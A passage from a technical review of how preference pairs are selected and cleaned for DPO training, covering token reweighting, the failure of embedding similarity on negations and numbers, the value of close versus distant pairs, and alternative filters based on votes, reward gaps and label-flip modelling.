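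| S below b | key | 1 + S |

With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4, for instance, a similarity of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.0025, 0.6 gives 1, and 0.3 gives 1.3. The rule for key tokens is odd because a completely unmatched token (S = 0) gets a weight of 1, less than a token with a partial match.

The published formulas contain two errors. The condition for transitional tokens swaps a and b. The formula for S rescales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of 1 and a weight of zero. The text instead describes rescaling over all the similarities between the two responses, which produces a range of scores and is presumably what the program does.

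A small added network sets the thresholds from the model's outputs during training. Li and colleagues train this network with an extra two-part loss. One part penalises similarity between the reweighted tokens of the two responses, and the other rewards a higher log probability for the chosen response.

AAO was tested on four models trained on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard, in the table, is another automated test that uses difficult prompts and a language model as judge.

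| Model | AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length, DPO | With AAO | Arena-Hard, DPO | With AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 22.45% | 28.36% | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 45.87% | 48.11% | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 20.45% | 25.01% | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 32.62% | 36.66% | 17.0% | 24.2% |

The 15-point gain on Arena-Hard is the largest. AAO also did better than DPO on safety. After training on HH-RLHF, the base Llama model gave harmless responses 91.3% of the time with AAO and 83.1% with DPO. AAO added only 0.4% to the training time in a run with Mistral. Random token weights lowered the base Llama model's length-corrected score to 19.07%, so reweighting alone does not explain the gain.

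It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from reducing the weight of shared words, because the extra loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which counteracts displacement whatever the token weights are. Li and colleagues found that the parts of this loss work best together. But Pang and colleagues had poor results when they added a similar term to ordinary DPO, so that term alone is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

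AAO's token vectors come from the input layer and do not depend on context, so it can miss differences in word order. If one response is "Water it daily" and the other is "Do not water it daily", the shared words contribute almost nothing to the loss and training concentrates on "Do not". But in "Paris, not Lyon" and "Lyon, not Paris", every token has an exact match in the other response, so almost nothing in the pair contributes to the loss.

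AAO works on pairs that are already labelled, so it does not reduce how many labels people must provide. It also does not protect against label errors. If a near-identical pair is mislabelled, the reweighting concentrates the mistaken update on the few words that differ.

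## When similarity gives the wrong verdict on a pair

Two responses can be nearly identical and still differ in the few words that decide which is better. For example, two answers to a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol might match word for word, except that one says 4 grams and the other says 14. A pharmacist could label this pair in seconds, but a filter that drops similar pairs would discard it. The filter can also keep pairs of responses that look very different but that people would rank more or less at random.

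### Small edits that reverse an answer

A short distance between embeddings implies a small reward gap only if quality changes slowly as the text changes. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on 8,327 short texts, including encyclopaedia entries, scientific abstracts and stories. For each text, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact or logical relation changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and a longer rewrite meant to keep every fact. The embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

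Negation causes similar trouble. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) started from sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It negated the first sentence of each pair and checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the partner as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer 51.57% of the time, averaged over several current embedding models. When the partner was a near-paraphrase, it was closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases. So the embeddings reflect negation, but only about as strongly as a moderate difference in content.

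Embedding models do worse with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, here 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy reached 62% for decimals such as 0.5 and fell to the level of guessing for four-digit whole numbers. The test compared questions with answers, so it doesn't measure the cosine similarity between the two answers, but it suggests that a wrong digit in a dose would barely change a response's embedding.

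The evidence closest to the dosage example comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which audits a check that an agent system uses to confirm that a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The check flags a rewrite when the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 instructions with altered meanings, which all scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about a study drug left the cosine at 0.96. A stricter threshold would have helped little, since 15 faithful rewrites scored in an overlapping range, from 0.87 to 0.99.

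Frias also measured how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than an altered one; guessing would give 50%. The two figures for each kind of edit come from two separately written sets of instructions.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a constraint | 48% | 47% |
| Negation | 43% | 44% |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 16% | 7% |
| Weakening "must" to "should" | 0% | 13% |

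The same audit contains a good argument against writing embeddings off. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In Frias's texts, the natural reversals had about 72% of their distinct words in common with the original, and full restatements only about 6%. Frias then wrote paraphrases that shared as many words with the original as the reversals did. On these, the two best of nine encoder set-ups placed the paraphrase closer than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The vectors do contain the difference in meaning, but in ordinary text the difference in wording swamps it. (With only ten pairs of each kind per task, the exact percentages are very uncertain.)

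### Why the cosine barely moves

A simple model shows how averaging hides small edits. Suppose a response has n tokens, and each contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. If someone replaces k tokens, the cosine between the old and new averages is

(n − k)/n

If someone instead adds m tokens at the end, it is

√( n/(n + m) )

In the model, changing one token gives a cosine of 0.995 for a 200-token answer and 0.95 for a 20-token answer. Doubling the 200-token answer with harmless extra text gives 0.71. Real hidden states depend on their context and share a large common part, so real cosines will be closer to 1. But the model explains why a filter may keep a pair with one padded response and drop a pair with one false response.

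In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about grant funding left its cosine similarity to the original at 0.98, while a version that differed in two words but kept the meaning scored 0.96.

Averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Adeola's model takes its embedding from the last token alone to avoid diluting small changes, but it still ranked the false near-copies higher almost every time.

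### Obvious to whom?

Some of these pairs are easy only for an annotator who knows the answer. *MedFabric* (2026) contains medical statements with a single word changed, such as one signalling protein swapped for another or "with" swapped for "without". Both versions read equally well, and only the source passage shows which is right. A crowdworker without the passage would be guessing, so it is sensible not to give them such a pair, even though the reward gap is large. A specialist could label it reliably.

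The annotators Bai and colleagues hired did little fact-checking, so the filter's decision on a close pair can be right for one group of annotators and wrong for another, even though the texts are the same.

Pairs like this may become more common as models improve. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examined false answers from ChatGPT in the HaluEval test set and classed 87% of them as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error. It argues that better-trained models make mistakes that stay close to the source text, and that embeddings miss these mistakes. Two samples from such a model could easily differ mainly in one wrong detail. But most of the edits in the other studies are artificial, so those studies don't show how common such pairs are in ordinary preference datasets.

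### Repairing the embeddings

One could try to make the embeddings more sensitive to the words that matter. Cao's method leaves the embedding model alone and changes the weight of each entry in its vectors. Given a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, it computes how much entry k adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, minus how much it adds to the cosine with the negation. Call the average of this difference over many examples v_k. The entry's weight is then

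w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σⱼ exp(a·vⱼ)

where a sets how far the weights depart from equality. Entries that help to tell paraphrases from negations count for more. Cao reports significant improvements on negation tasks but recommends the original weights for everything else, because the new ones give up some information about topic.

Other researchers retrain the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Adeola trained an encoder to rank faithful rewrites above false near-copies, but its success rate on new texts rose from 0.42% to only 29.37%. The retraining also made its embeddings less useful for telling whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of a classifier using them for this task fell from 71% to 53%.

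Frias tried replacing cosine similarity with a model built to detect contradictions. The model ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions, but only 53% of the time on a set written in a separate session. A developer who tested this replacement only on examples they wrote themselves would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

### Distant pairs that people still cannot rank

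Embeddings can also place two responses far apart when neither is better. For example, one answer about pruning roses might use short bullet points while another gives the same advice in friendly paragraphs. Adeola also measured texts that a model had rewritten in several styles, and the original encoder gave different versions of the same text an average cosine of 0.79. A filter using that encoder would treat the two rose answers as a good pair to label, even though the label would mostly reflect one annotator's taste in formatting.

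If most users want short bullet points, a label that favours them is informative and the model should learn from it. Such labels are a problem when users' tastes are evenly split, or when the developer wanted to teach accuracy but the labels reflect preferences about layout.

Disagreement about values is harder to handle, because each annotator may feel sure. Suppose the two responses to a borderline request are a refusal and a full answer, and 60% of people prefer the refusal while 40% prefer the answer. If everyone sees a reward gap of 3 in favour of their preferred response, each person picks it 95% of the time, and the refusal wins 59% of labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the percentage would be the same if everyone saw a gap of only 0.37 in favour of the refusal.

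Asking more people would not distinguish these two cases. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time in both. Asking the same person again would distinguish them, provided that the person doesn't simply remember the first answer:

| Cause of the 59% split | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees a near-tie | 52% | 52% |
| People hold opposed values | 52% | 91% |

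If the majority's choice is taken as correct, 41% of the labels are errors in both cases, but in the second case hardly any annotators made a mistake. Neither a filter nor more careful annotators can resolve the second case. The developer has to decide whose preferences count or train separate models for different groups.

HH-RLHF's instructions contain a similar conflict. The same refusal could lose in the helpfulness comparisons and win in the harmlessness ones, although the similarity between the two replies would be the same in both cases.

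Selecting distant pairs may concentrate value disputes. If these disputes make up 5% of a dataset and all fall in the less similar half, keeping only that half raises their share to 10%. In the GPT-4 relabelling test by Zhang and colleagues, the less similar half still had the highest agreement with the original labels, so near-ties among the close pairs probably outnumbered any extra disputes among the distant ones in that dataset. The result could differ for a dataset about politics or religion.

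### How length and style enter the selection

Topic usually affects similarity more than style does. In Adeola's test on restyled texts, the original encoder ranked the same content in a different style as more similar than different content 99.87% of the time. But two responses to one prompt share a topic, and much of the remaining variation is in wording, length and format. These differences can therefore determine which pair counts as most distant.

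Length had a clear effect in the same study. Adeola sorted the faithful rewrites by how much longer they were than the original. In the quarter that expanded least (under 3.56 times), the rewrites' cosines averaged 0.12 below those of the false near-copies. In the quarter that expanded most (at least 6.70 times), they averaged 0.22 below. Length may not account for all of the difference, because the longer rewrites also had more room for elaborate phrasing and the encoder cut off the longest ones.

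Selecting distant pairs can turn a mild preference for long answers into a stronger training signal. Suppose that 30% of pairs differ greatly in length and the longer response wins 65% of those. Per 100 pairs, the longer response wins about 9 more times than it loses. If such pairs make up 50% of the distant half, the difference rises to 15 per 100 selected pairs, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

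To study what models learn from irrelevant differences, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in each of 200 training pairs. Only 36% to 43% of these were differences the model ought to learn, such as the chosen response being more truthful. The rest included tone and writing style, as well as qualities on which the chosen response was worse. When they compared the model's answers from before and after DPO in the same way, the kinds of difference that were common in the training pairs were also common between the old and new answers.

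Only 19% of the changes in Llama 2's answers were desirable when the chosen response always came from a stronger model than the rejected one. The figure was 30% when Llama 2 wrote both responses and a reward model picked the better one.

Their win rates for the first kind of training need careful reading. In the main results, Llama 3.2 1B's length-corrected win rate falls from 14.2% to 10.3% when the responses come from Gemma and Mistral. The appendix lists 10.3% for Gemma and Llama 3, and 17.8% for Gemma and Mistral, which would be an improvement. For Llama 2, the raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, but the length-corrected rate rose slightly and the average answer became 22% shorter. Part of the apparent harm to Llama 2 may be due to the judge's bias toward longer answers.

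The harm was plainer in a test on school mathematics, where Huang and Goyal used human-written solutions as the chosen responses and Llama 2's own solutions as the rejected ones. After DPO, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The model learned to write more digits, which were more frequent in the human solutions, and often produced repetitive, nonsensical calculations.

Zhang and colleagues excluded long responses from SHP-2, but one response in a pair can still be several times as long as the other. They do not report matching responses for length or style. The simplest precaution is to compare only responses of similar length, for example with neither more than 20% longer than the other, before ranking the pairs by distance. This leaves fewer candidate pairs, so the developer may need to sample more responses per prompt.

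### The case for training on close pairs

If two answers differ only in the dose, a correct label can only reflect the dose. If they also differ in tone, length and layout, training on that label rewards all of those differences, and the model needs many more pairs to learn which one mattered. On this view, close pairs are the most valuable to collect. Zhang and colleagues tested the closest-pair rule with this benefit in mind.

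DCRM, the score that Huang and Goyal propose, follows from this reasoning because it divides the reward gap by the distance between the responses. It correlated with improvement across datasets and also did well as a selection rule. In one set of experiments, Huang and Goyal sampled several responses from each of two models and paired responses across the models. They compared three ways of choosing a pair: a basic pairing of one sample from each model, the pair with the largest reward gap, and the pair with the highest DCRM. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

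| Model trained | One sample from each | Largest reward gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0% | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 22.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The last two columns are the best evidence for pairing similar responses, because both rules select from the same pool. For Llama 3.2, the pairs selected by DCRM had a 14% smaller average reward gap and a 24% smaller edit distance, yet the model trained on them did better. DCRM led for all three models, though its lead for Llama 2 is small enough to be chance.

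Choosing pairs by similarity alone worked poorly. When Huang and Goyal picked the pair with the smallest distance and ignored the reward gap, Llama 2 reached 14.8%, compared with 12.6% before training and 22.4% with the full score. Pairs chosen this way contain few irrelevant differences, but they also contain few useful ones.

None of this tests embedding distance directly. DCRM uses edit distance and the difference in log probability, which can diverge from cosine similarity. Moving a paragraph from the start of an answer to the end produces a large edit distance but may barely change the average embedding. A full paraphrase also has a large edit distance, but its cosine similarity to the original depends on the encoder.

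Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, also found an advantage for pairs that seem hard. They first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs, then had it write eight responses to each new prompt, giving 28 possible pairs. They used the trained model's DPO margins to predict how strongly it would favour one response in each pair. They then sent the pair with the smallest predicted margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair to a reward model for labelling.

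Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results, and training on those with the largest gave the worst. The pattern also held for selection across the whole set of prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others lowered the win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins raised it. Over three rounds of generating, labelling and training, small-margin selection kept improving the model, whereas random selection eventually made it worse.

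The trained model's ranking matched the reward model's label in 55% of the small-margin pairs, little better than chance, compared with 63% of the large-margin pairs. A human annotator might have struggled with the small-margin pairs, but the labels came from a reward model that always labels a pair the same way and was also used to evaluate the results. Yang and colleagues checked the trained models with GPT-4 as well, and they note that their experiments ignore how labelling difficulty varies.

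Another approach is to create close pairs deliberately. As Huang and Goyal describe it, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) have a stronger model revise the rejected response, so the two versions differ mainly in the intended improvements. The revision is automatically labelled as the chosen response, so nobody has to compare the two. The method depends on having a stronger model whose revisions actually improve the response.

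### When close pairs are worth their labels

Much of the apparent conflict comes down to who supplies the label. Let v be what a pair would teach with a perfect label and e the chance that its label is wrong. Early in DPO, wrong labels reduce the average training signal by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the pair is worth roughly

v × (1 − 2e)

Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of distant pairs and 35% of close ones. The factors are 0.8 and 0.3, so a close pair has to be 2.7 times as informative as a distant one to be equally useful. If a specialist or an automatic test reduces the error rate on close pairs to 10% too, a close pair only has to be as informative as a distant one. This fits the difference between Zhang and colleagues, whose HH-RLHF labels came from crowdworkers, and Yang and colleagues, whose labels were correct by definition.

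Label reliability is only part of the explanation. Jinnai and Honda also used a reward model to label their pairs, and near-copies still did worse than random pairs. Huang and Goyal's closest pairs, chosen without regard to the reward gap, did much worse than the pairs with the highest DCRM. Both results make sense if a close pair also needs a real difference in quality. For near-duplicates, v is close to zero, so even a perfect label cannot help.

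The results of Yang and colleagues are harder to interpret here, because a small predicted margin does not mean that the responses are similar. A model may rate two completely different essays equally, giving the pair a small margin but a low cosine similarity. Their method looks for pairs that the model rates about equally, while DCRM looks for pairs that the judge rates far apart. These aims are compatible, since the most useful pair may be one with a large gap in the judge's ratings and little gap in the model's. But Yang and colleagues did not measure embedding similarity, so their experiments cannot show whether it helped or hurt.

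Correct labels also do not prevent likelihood displacement, which the CHES score is designed to predict. A developer who adds close pairs should therefore check that the chosen responses are not losing probability to bad ones.

### Data to exempt from the filter

The filter should keep a pair of similar responses when a small difference can make one right and the other wrong, and there is a reliable way to check which is right. Several kinds of data meet both conditions.

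| Data | Example of a decisive edit | Source of a reliable label |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers | 36 instead of 63 | comparing the final answer |
| Code | < instead of <= | running tests |
| Medicine and other technical facts | 14 grams instead of 4 | a specialist or a source document |
| Rules and permissions | "may" instead of "may not" | an annotator with the rule at hand |
| Deliberate revisions | one corrected sentence | the revision process, with spot checks |

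The code example shows why the exemption should not depend on the size of the edit. Replacing < with <= can make a program read past the end of a list, while renaming a variable throughout changes far more characters but not the program's behaviour. Tests distinguish these cases without an embedding.

In mixed data, a developer could line up the two responses in each close pair and look only at the words that differ. If these include a number, a unit, a negation, a word such as "must" or "unless", or a symbol in code, the pair goes to a person or tool that can check it. The filter still applies to the other close pairs. The failures above suggest this rule, but none of these studies tested it. It would miss some decisive changes, such as swapping one protein for another, and would send some trivial ones to be checked, such as writing "10" for "ten".

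Highlighting the words that differ might also help annotators, since a changed digit is easy to overlook in two long answers. They would still need a way to find out which digit is right.

For distant pairs on contested subjects, a single label is weak evidence of how other people would choose, so part of the budget should go to collecting several labels per pair and asking some annotators to label the same pair twice. Skipping the closest pairs still makes sense for ordinary conversation, where a one-word difference seldom changes which response is better and no answer key exists.

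## Comparison with other ways of cleaning preference data

The main alternatives to the similarity filter use annotators' votes, their stated confidence or a trained model's scores. Most need labels before they can filter any pairs.

### Voting and the price of extra labels

Suppose three people label a pair independently, and each has a chance e of picking the response that most people consider worse. Their majority vote is wrong with probability

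3e²(1 − e) + e³

| Error rate of one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting removes most errors on clear pairs but helps little with near-ties, where it mainly confirms that people disagree. It also does not remove errors that annotators share, such as the crowdworkers' preference for replies with dead links.

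Annotators could also label new pairs instead of relabelling the same ones. With 30,000 labels, they can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. Early in DPO, the ratio of signal to random scatter is proportional to √n × (1 − 2e), where n is the number of pairs and e is the error rate of the final labels. If each annotator has a 25% error rate and n is measured in units of 10,000 pairs, this gives √3 × 0.5 = 0.87 for single labels and 0.69 for majority votes of three. The ratio is at least 15% higher for single labels at every annotator error rate. The calculation assumes that more prompts and responses are free and equally useful, which is roughly true for chat data but false for, say, rare medical cases. It supports the decision by Stiennon and colleagues to collect mostly single labels.

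Measuring how divided people are over a pair takes many more labels than finding which response the majority prefers. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels a pair needs to estimate the share of people who prefer one response to within 10 percentage points. When that share is between 30% and 70%, the number ranges from 28 labels at 75% confidence to 97 at 95% confidence, a workload they call unacceptable. By contrast, when people split 70 to 30, a vote of five identifies the majority's choice 84% of the time.

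The best figure for second opinions is the 95% agreement that the summarisation researchers reached through discussion. None of the studies covered here compared DPO training on majority votes with DPO training on a larger number of single labels, so the argument about labelling budgets remains untested.

### Confidence ratings and the Llama 3 precedent

Annotators can rate how much better the chosen response is as they choose it, which takes almost no extra effort. Filtering by such ratings has had mixed results. Bai and colleagues left out their crowdworkers' weakest preferences and still had low agreement on the rest. Stiennon and colleagues got worse reward models when they dropped low-confidence labels. MixDPO had the largest gain, but it used ratings from language models and kept the near-ties for another kind of training.

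Ratings from models have their own problems. Djuhera and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, and that people agreed with the dataset's preferences only 59 to 68% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) as a precedent for their filter. The report describes discarding samples with "similar responses", which in context refers to annotators' ratings. Annotators rated each preference on a four-level scale, from marginally better to significantly better, and Meta trained on pairs from the top two levels. The report describes no comparison of the two texts or their embeddings at this step.

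Meta used embeddings to remove near-duplicate conversations from its supervised fine-tuning data. That step compares separate training examples, whereas *REAL* compares two responses to the same prompt.

Llama 3 is a precedent for dropping near-ties based on human judgement, which can lead to the opposite decision from a similarity filter. A pharmacist would rate the correct paracetamol dose as significantly better than 14 grams, so Meta's rule would keep that pair even if the two answers had similar embeddings. An annotator would probably rate one of the two answers about pruning roses only "marginally better", and the rule would then drop that pair, however different the embeddings.

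### Filtering by reward gap

Lin and colleagues train a reward model on the full dataset and use the absolute gap between its scores for two responses to estimate how far apart the responses are in quality. They call this gap the Preference Difference (PD) and discard the pairs where it is smallest. For DPO, they train a model on the full dataset and use the absolute difference between the two responses' log ratios instead.

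Because PD uses an absolute value, it ignores which response was labelled as chosen. If the reward model scores a chosen response 3 points below the rejected one, the signed average that Wang and colleagues used would flag the label as probably reversed, but PD would rank the pair among the best in the dataset. PD therefore removes near-ties but keeps pairs whose labels strongly disagree with the reward model's scores.

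To check the score, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each and sorted the pairs by PD. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and matched the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on more than half of pairs and matched the labels 83% of the time. Repeated judgements measure GPT-4's consistency rather than disagreement between people, but its agreement with the labels differed greatly between the two groups.

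The table shows the results for DPO with Llama 2 7B. The win rates are against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 63.3% | 43.0% | 53.1% |
| All pairs | 74.8% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Random 90% | 69.5% | 54.9% | 62.2% |
| 60% with the largest PD | 79.1% | 68.2% | 73.6% |

Here the filtered data gave better results than the full dataset, a comparison that Zhang and colleagues did not make for the similarity filter. The size of the gain is uncertain because Lin and colleagues tried several cutoffs and reported the best one. In their reinforcement learning experiment with Mistral 7B, the best random subset, with 40% of the data deleted, reached 68.8%, while the full dataset reached 64.3%. Random deletion should not help, so picking the best of several runs can add about four points. PD reached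 75.0% in that experiment, and across three models it beat the best random subset by 6 to 9 points.

The theory offered for PD is less convincing. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label with the loss from labelling the same pair many times. If a share p of people prefer the chosen response and the model's reward gap is d, the squared difference between the two losses is

(1 − p)² × d²

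They average the two factors separately and conclude that the mismatch is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs. But in the Bradley–Terry model p is σ(d), so the factors cannot vary independently. Substituting σ(d) into the formula gives a mismatch of zero at d = 0, a peak of about 0.08 near d = 1.3, and 0.02 at d = 3. By this calculation, near-ties contribute almost nothing to the mismatch, so the mismatch cannot explain why removing them helps.

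Reward models trained on the filtered data ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as models trained on random subsets of the same size. The filter did raise their "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ(d), which measures how confident a reward model is. More confident reward models may give reinforcement learning a clearer signal, but DPO has no separate reward model, so its gain needs another explanation.

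### Dropping labels that a reward model contradicts

Djuhera and colleagues filtered pairs by the sign of the reward gap. They scored every response with FsfairX, a reward model that other researchers had trained on separate preference data, and dropped each pair in which the rejected response scored higher. This removed 20 to 30% of pairs from four of the five datasets. They then ran DPO on each dataset with and without the filter and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code.

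| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The table doesn't include random subsets of equal size for comparison, but deleting pairs at random would be unlikely to raise all ten.

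Such a filter can help even if most of the labels it discards are correct. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong, the reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs, and these errors are independent. The labels and the reward model then disagree on 29% of pairs, and the label is right in 59% of those disagreements. Reversing the disputed labels would therefore add more errors than it removed. Discarding them leaves 71% of the pairs, with an error rate of 4%, and raises the signal-to-scatter measure from 0.70 to 0.77. If the reward model is wrong on 30% of pairs, the measure is only 0.69 after filtering, so the filter no longer helps. The choice of reward model therefore matters, since UltraFeedback's own was wrong 29 to 34% of the time.

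It is optimistic to assume that annotators' errors are independent of the reward model's. If both are biased towards long answers, they will produce the same wrong labels, and the filter will keep them.

In a separate experiment, Djuhera and colleagues built mixtures from all five datasets. Llama scored 51.7 and Qwen 57.8 when trained on a mixture made with the reward-model filter alone, both lower than with unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 22.7 to 13.8. The mix of tasks probably explains much of the decline, since the filter is applied to each pair separately and does not keep the tasks in proportion.

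The final mixture, UltraMix, also required clear prompts and highly scored chosen responses, removed repeated prompts, and restored some of the mathematics, code and general questions that the earlier steps had cut. It scored 56.0 and 62.1 with the two models, using 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. Omitting only the reward-model filter lowered the score by about 3 points with each model. Like the earlier steps, a similarity filter could upset the balance of tasks, because tasks with short factual answers tend to produce pairs of similar responses.

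### Learning from the dataset's own consistency

An outside reward model may be unreliable on a specialised dataset. In *Preference Consistency Matters*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2025) train proxy models on the dataset they want to clean, then use these models to detect and remove ambiguous annotations automatically. They report a marked improvement on a range of instruction-following tasks.

The approach can work because a model trained on many pairs learns what the labels have in common. If annotators usually prefer answers that address the question, a label that favours an evasive answer will conflict with the pattern the model has learned. Wang and colleagues applied the same principle with ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF and found a group of labels that were mostly reversed.

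A proxy that has trained on a mislabelled pair several times may also reproduce the wrong label with confidence. Dividing the data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four can guard against this. It does not help with a systematic error, which appears in all five parts. A proxy trained on the crowdworkers' choices would learn to prefer responses with dead links, and might flag the labels of the few annotators who had checked the links.

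### Removing poor chosen responses

A label can be correct and still teach a model to write badly, if both responses are poor. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, address this case. They train a reward model on the preference data, then repeat these steps in every epoch of DPO:

1. The model being trained writes one new response to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores the new response and the dataset's chosen response.
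3. If the new response scores higher, the pair leaves the training set.
4. DPO runs for one epoch on the remaining pairs.

As the model improves, fewer of the chosen responses are good enough to keep. The reasoning fits Pan and colleagues' findings on the importance of chosen responses. If DPO lowers the probability of a good rejected response, the model can still write many other good ones, but raising the probability of a bad response takes probability from other responses, often better ones.

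The method removes some pairs with reversed labels by accident. Suppose a pair's responses have rewards of 2 and 0, and the model typically writes responses with a reward of 1. The method keeps the pair if the label is correct, because the chosen response scores 2, and removes it if the label is reversed, because the chosen response then scores 0. But it keeps near-ties between good responses, such as a pair scoring 2.0 and 1.9, whichever response is chosen.

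Morimura and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts with Pythia 2.8B. They treated the original responses as high quality and used them for a quarter of the data. For the rest, they generated responses with the fine-tuned model and had a large reward model label them. GPT-4o compared the trained models with the model before DPO. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% with plain DPO to 62.8% on helpfulness, and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness. These are averages over three runs, with standard errors of at most 1.5 points.

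The gain depends on uneven data quality. In another experiment, the chosen response was the better of two in half the pairs and the best of sixteen in the other half. Filtered DPO on this mixture did about as well as plain DPO on pairs that all used the best of sixteen. On pairs that all used the better of two, filtered DPO improved a smaller model's score by 4.1%, with a standard error of 1.9%.

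Morimura and colleagues tried discarding a pair only when the new response scored higher by some margin, and larger margins generally made the results worse. They had expected a margin to help because reward models make mistakes. The extra computation is mainly generation, since the model has to answer every remaining prompt in every epoch, which takes much longer than embedding the two existing answers once.

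### Modelling label errors in the loss

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep every pair and change the DPO loss to

L = −log( (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) )

Here p is the trained model's probability that the chosen response is really better, given by σ of the DPO margin, and ε is the estimated chance that the label was flipped after the annotator chose. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance of seeing the recorded label, either because the annotator's preference was recorded unchanged or because the opposite preference was flipped.

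A logistic regression predicts a separate ε for each pair from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log probabilities and implicit rewards. These six numbers stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places.

The new loss changes how hard each pair pushes the model. Ordinary DPO gives a pair the weight 1 − p, and the new loss multiplies that weight by

(1 − 2ε) p / ( (1 − 2ε) p + ε )

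A margin of −3 on a pair means that the model's preference strongly contradicts the label. Ordinary DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.95. With ε = 0.2 the weight falls to 0.12, so the suspicious label has much less influence on training. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training favours the response labelled as rejected.

The difficulty lies in telling a flipped label from a near-tie. The chance of seeing the recorded label differs from one half by

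(1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If people label a pair one way 60% of the time, the labels fit p = 0.6 with no flips and p = 0.75 with a 30% chance of a flip equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the right model when ε is accurate, but its accuracy depends on whether label errors follow the six features.

In their main tests, they made the errors follow such features by using a logistic formula to decide which labels to reverse. They then trained Pythia 1B and compared it with the model before preference training. HH Golden is a version of HH-RLHF with a wider quality gap between the two responses.

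| Dataset and share of labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 67.00% | 66.80% | 66.85% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 64.35% | 67.25% | 69.80% |
| HH Golden, none | 87.00% | 88.35% | 88.70% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 26.85% | 54.10% | 78.60% |

The improvement on HH Golden with 40% flips is large. However, the method's predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with average response length, and real annotators' errors are unlikely to be so regular. The rows without added flips are closer to ordinary use because the only errors are the datasets' own. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the method matched plain DPO in win rate but ranked held-out pairs more accurately (73.1% against 68.2%).

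The extra computation is small, because DPO already calculates the probabilities that the regression uses. Xu and colleagues could also add cosine similarity as a seventh feature, since it also stays the same when the responses are swapped. The regression could then learn from the data whether close pairs have more label errors, so a developer would not have to assume that they do. None of these studies has tested this.

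### How active selection did against random choice

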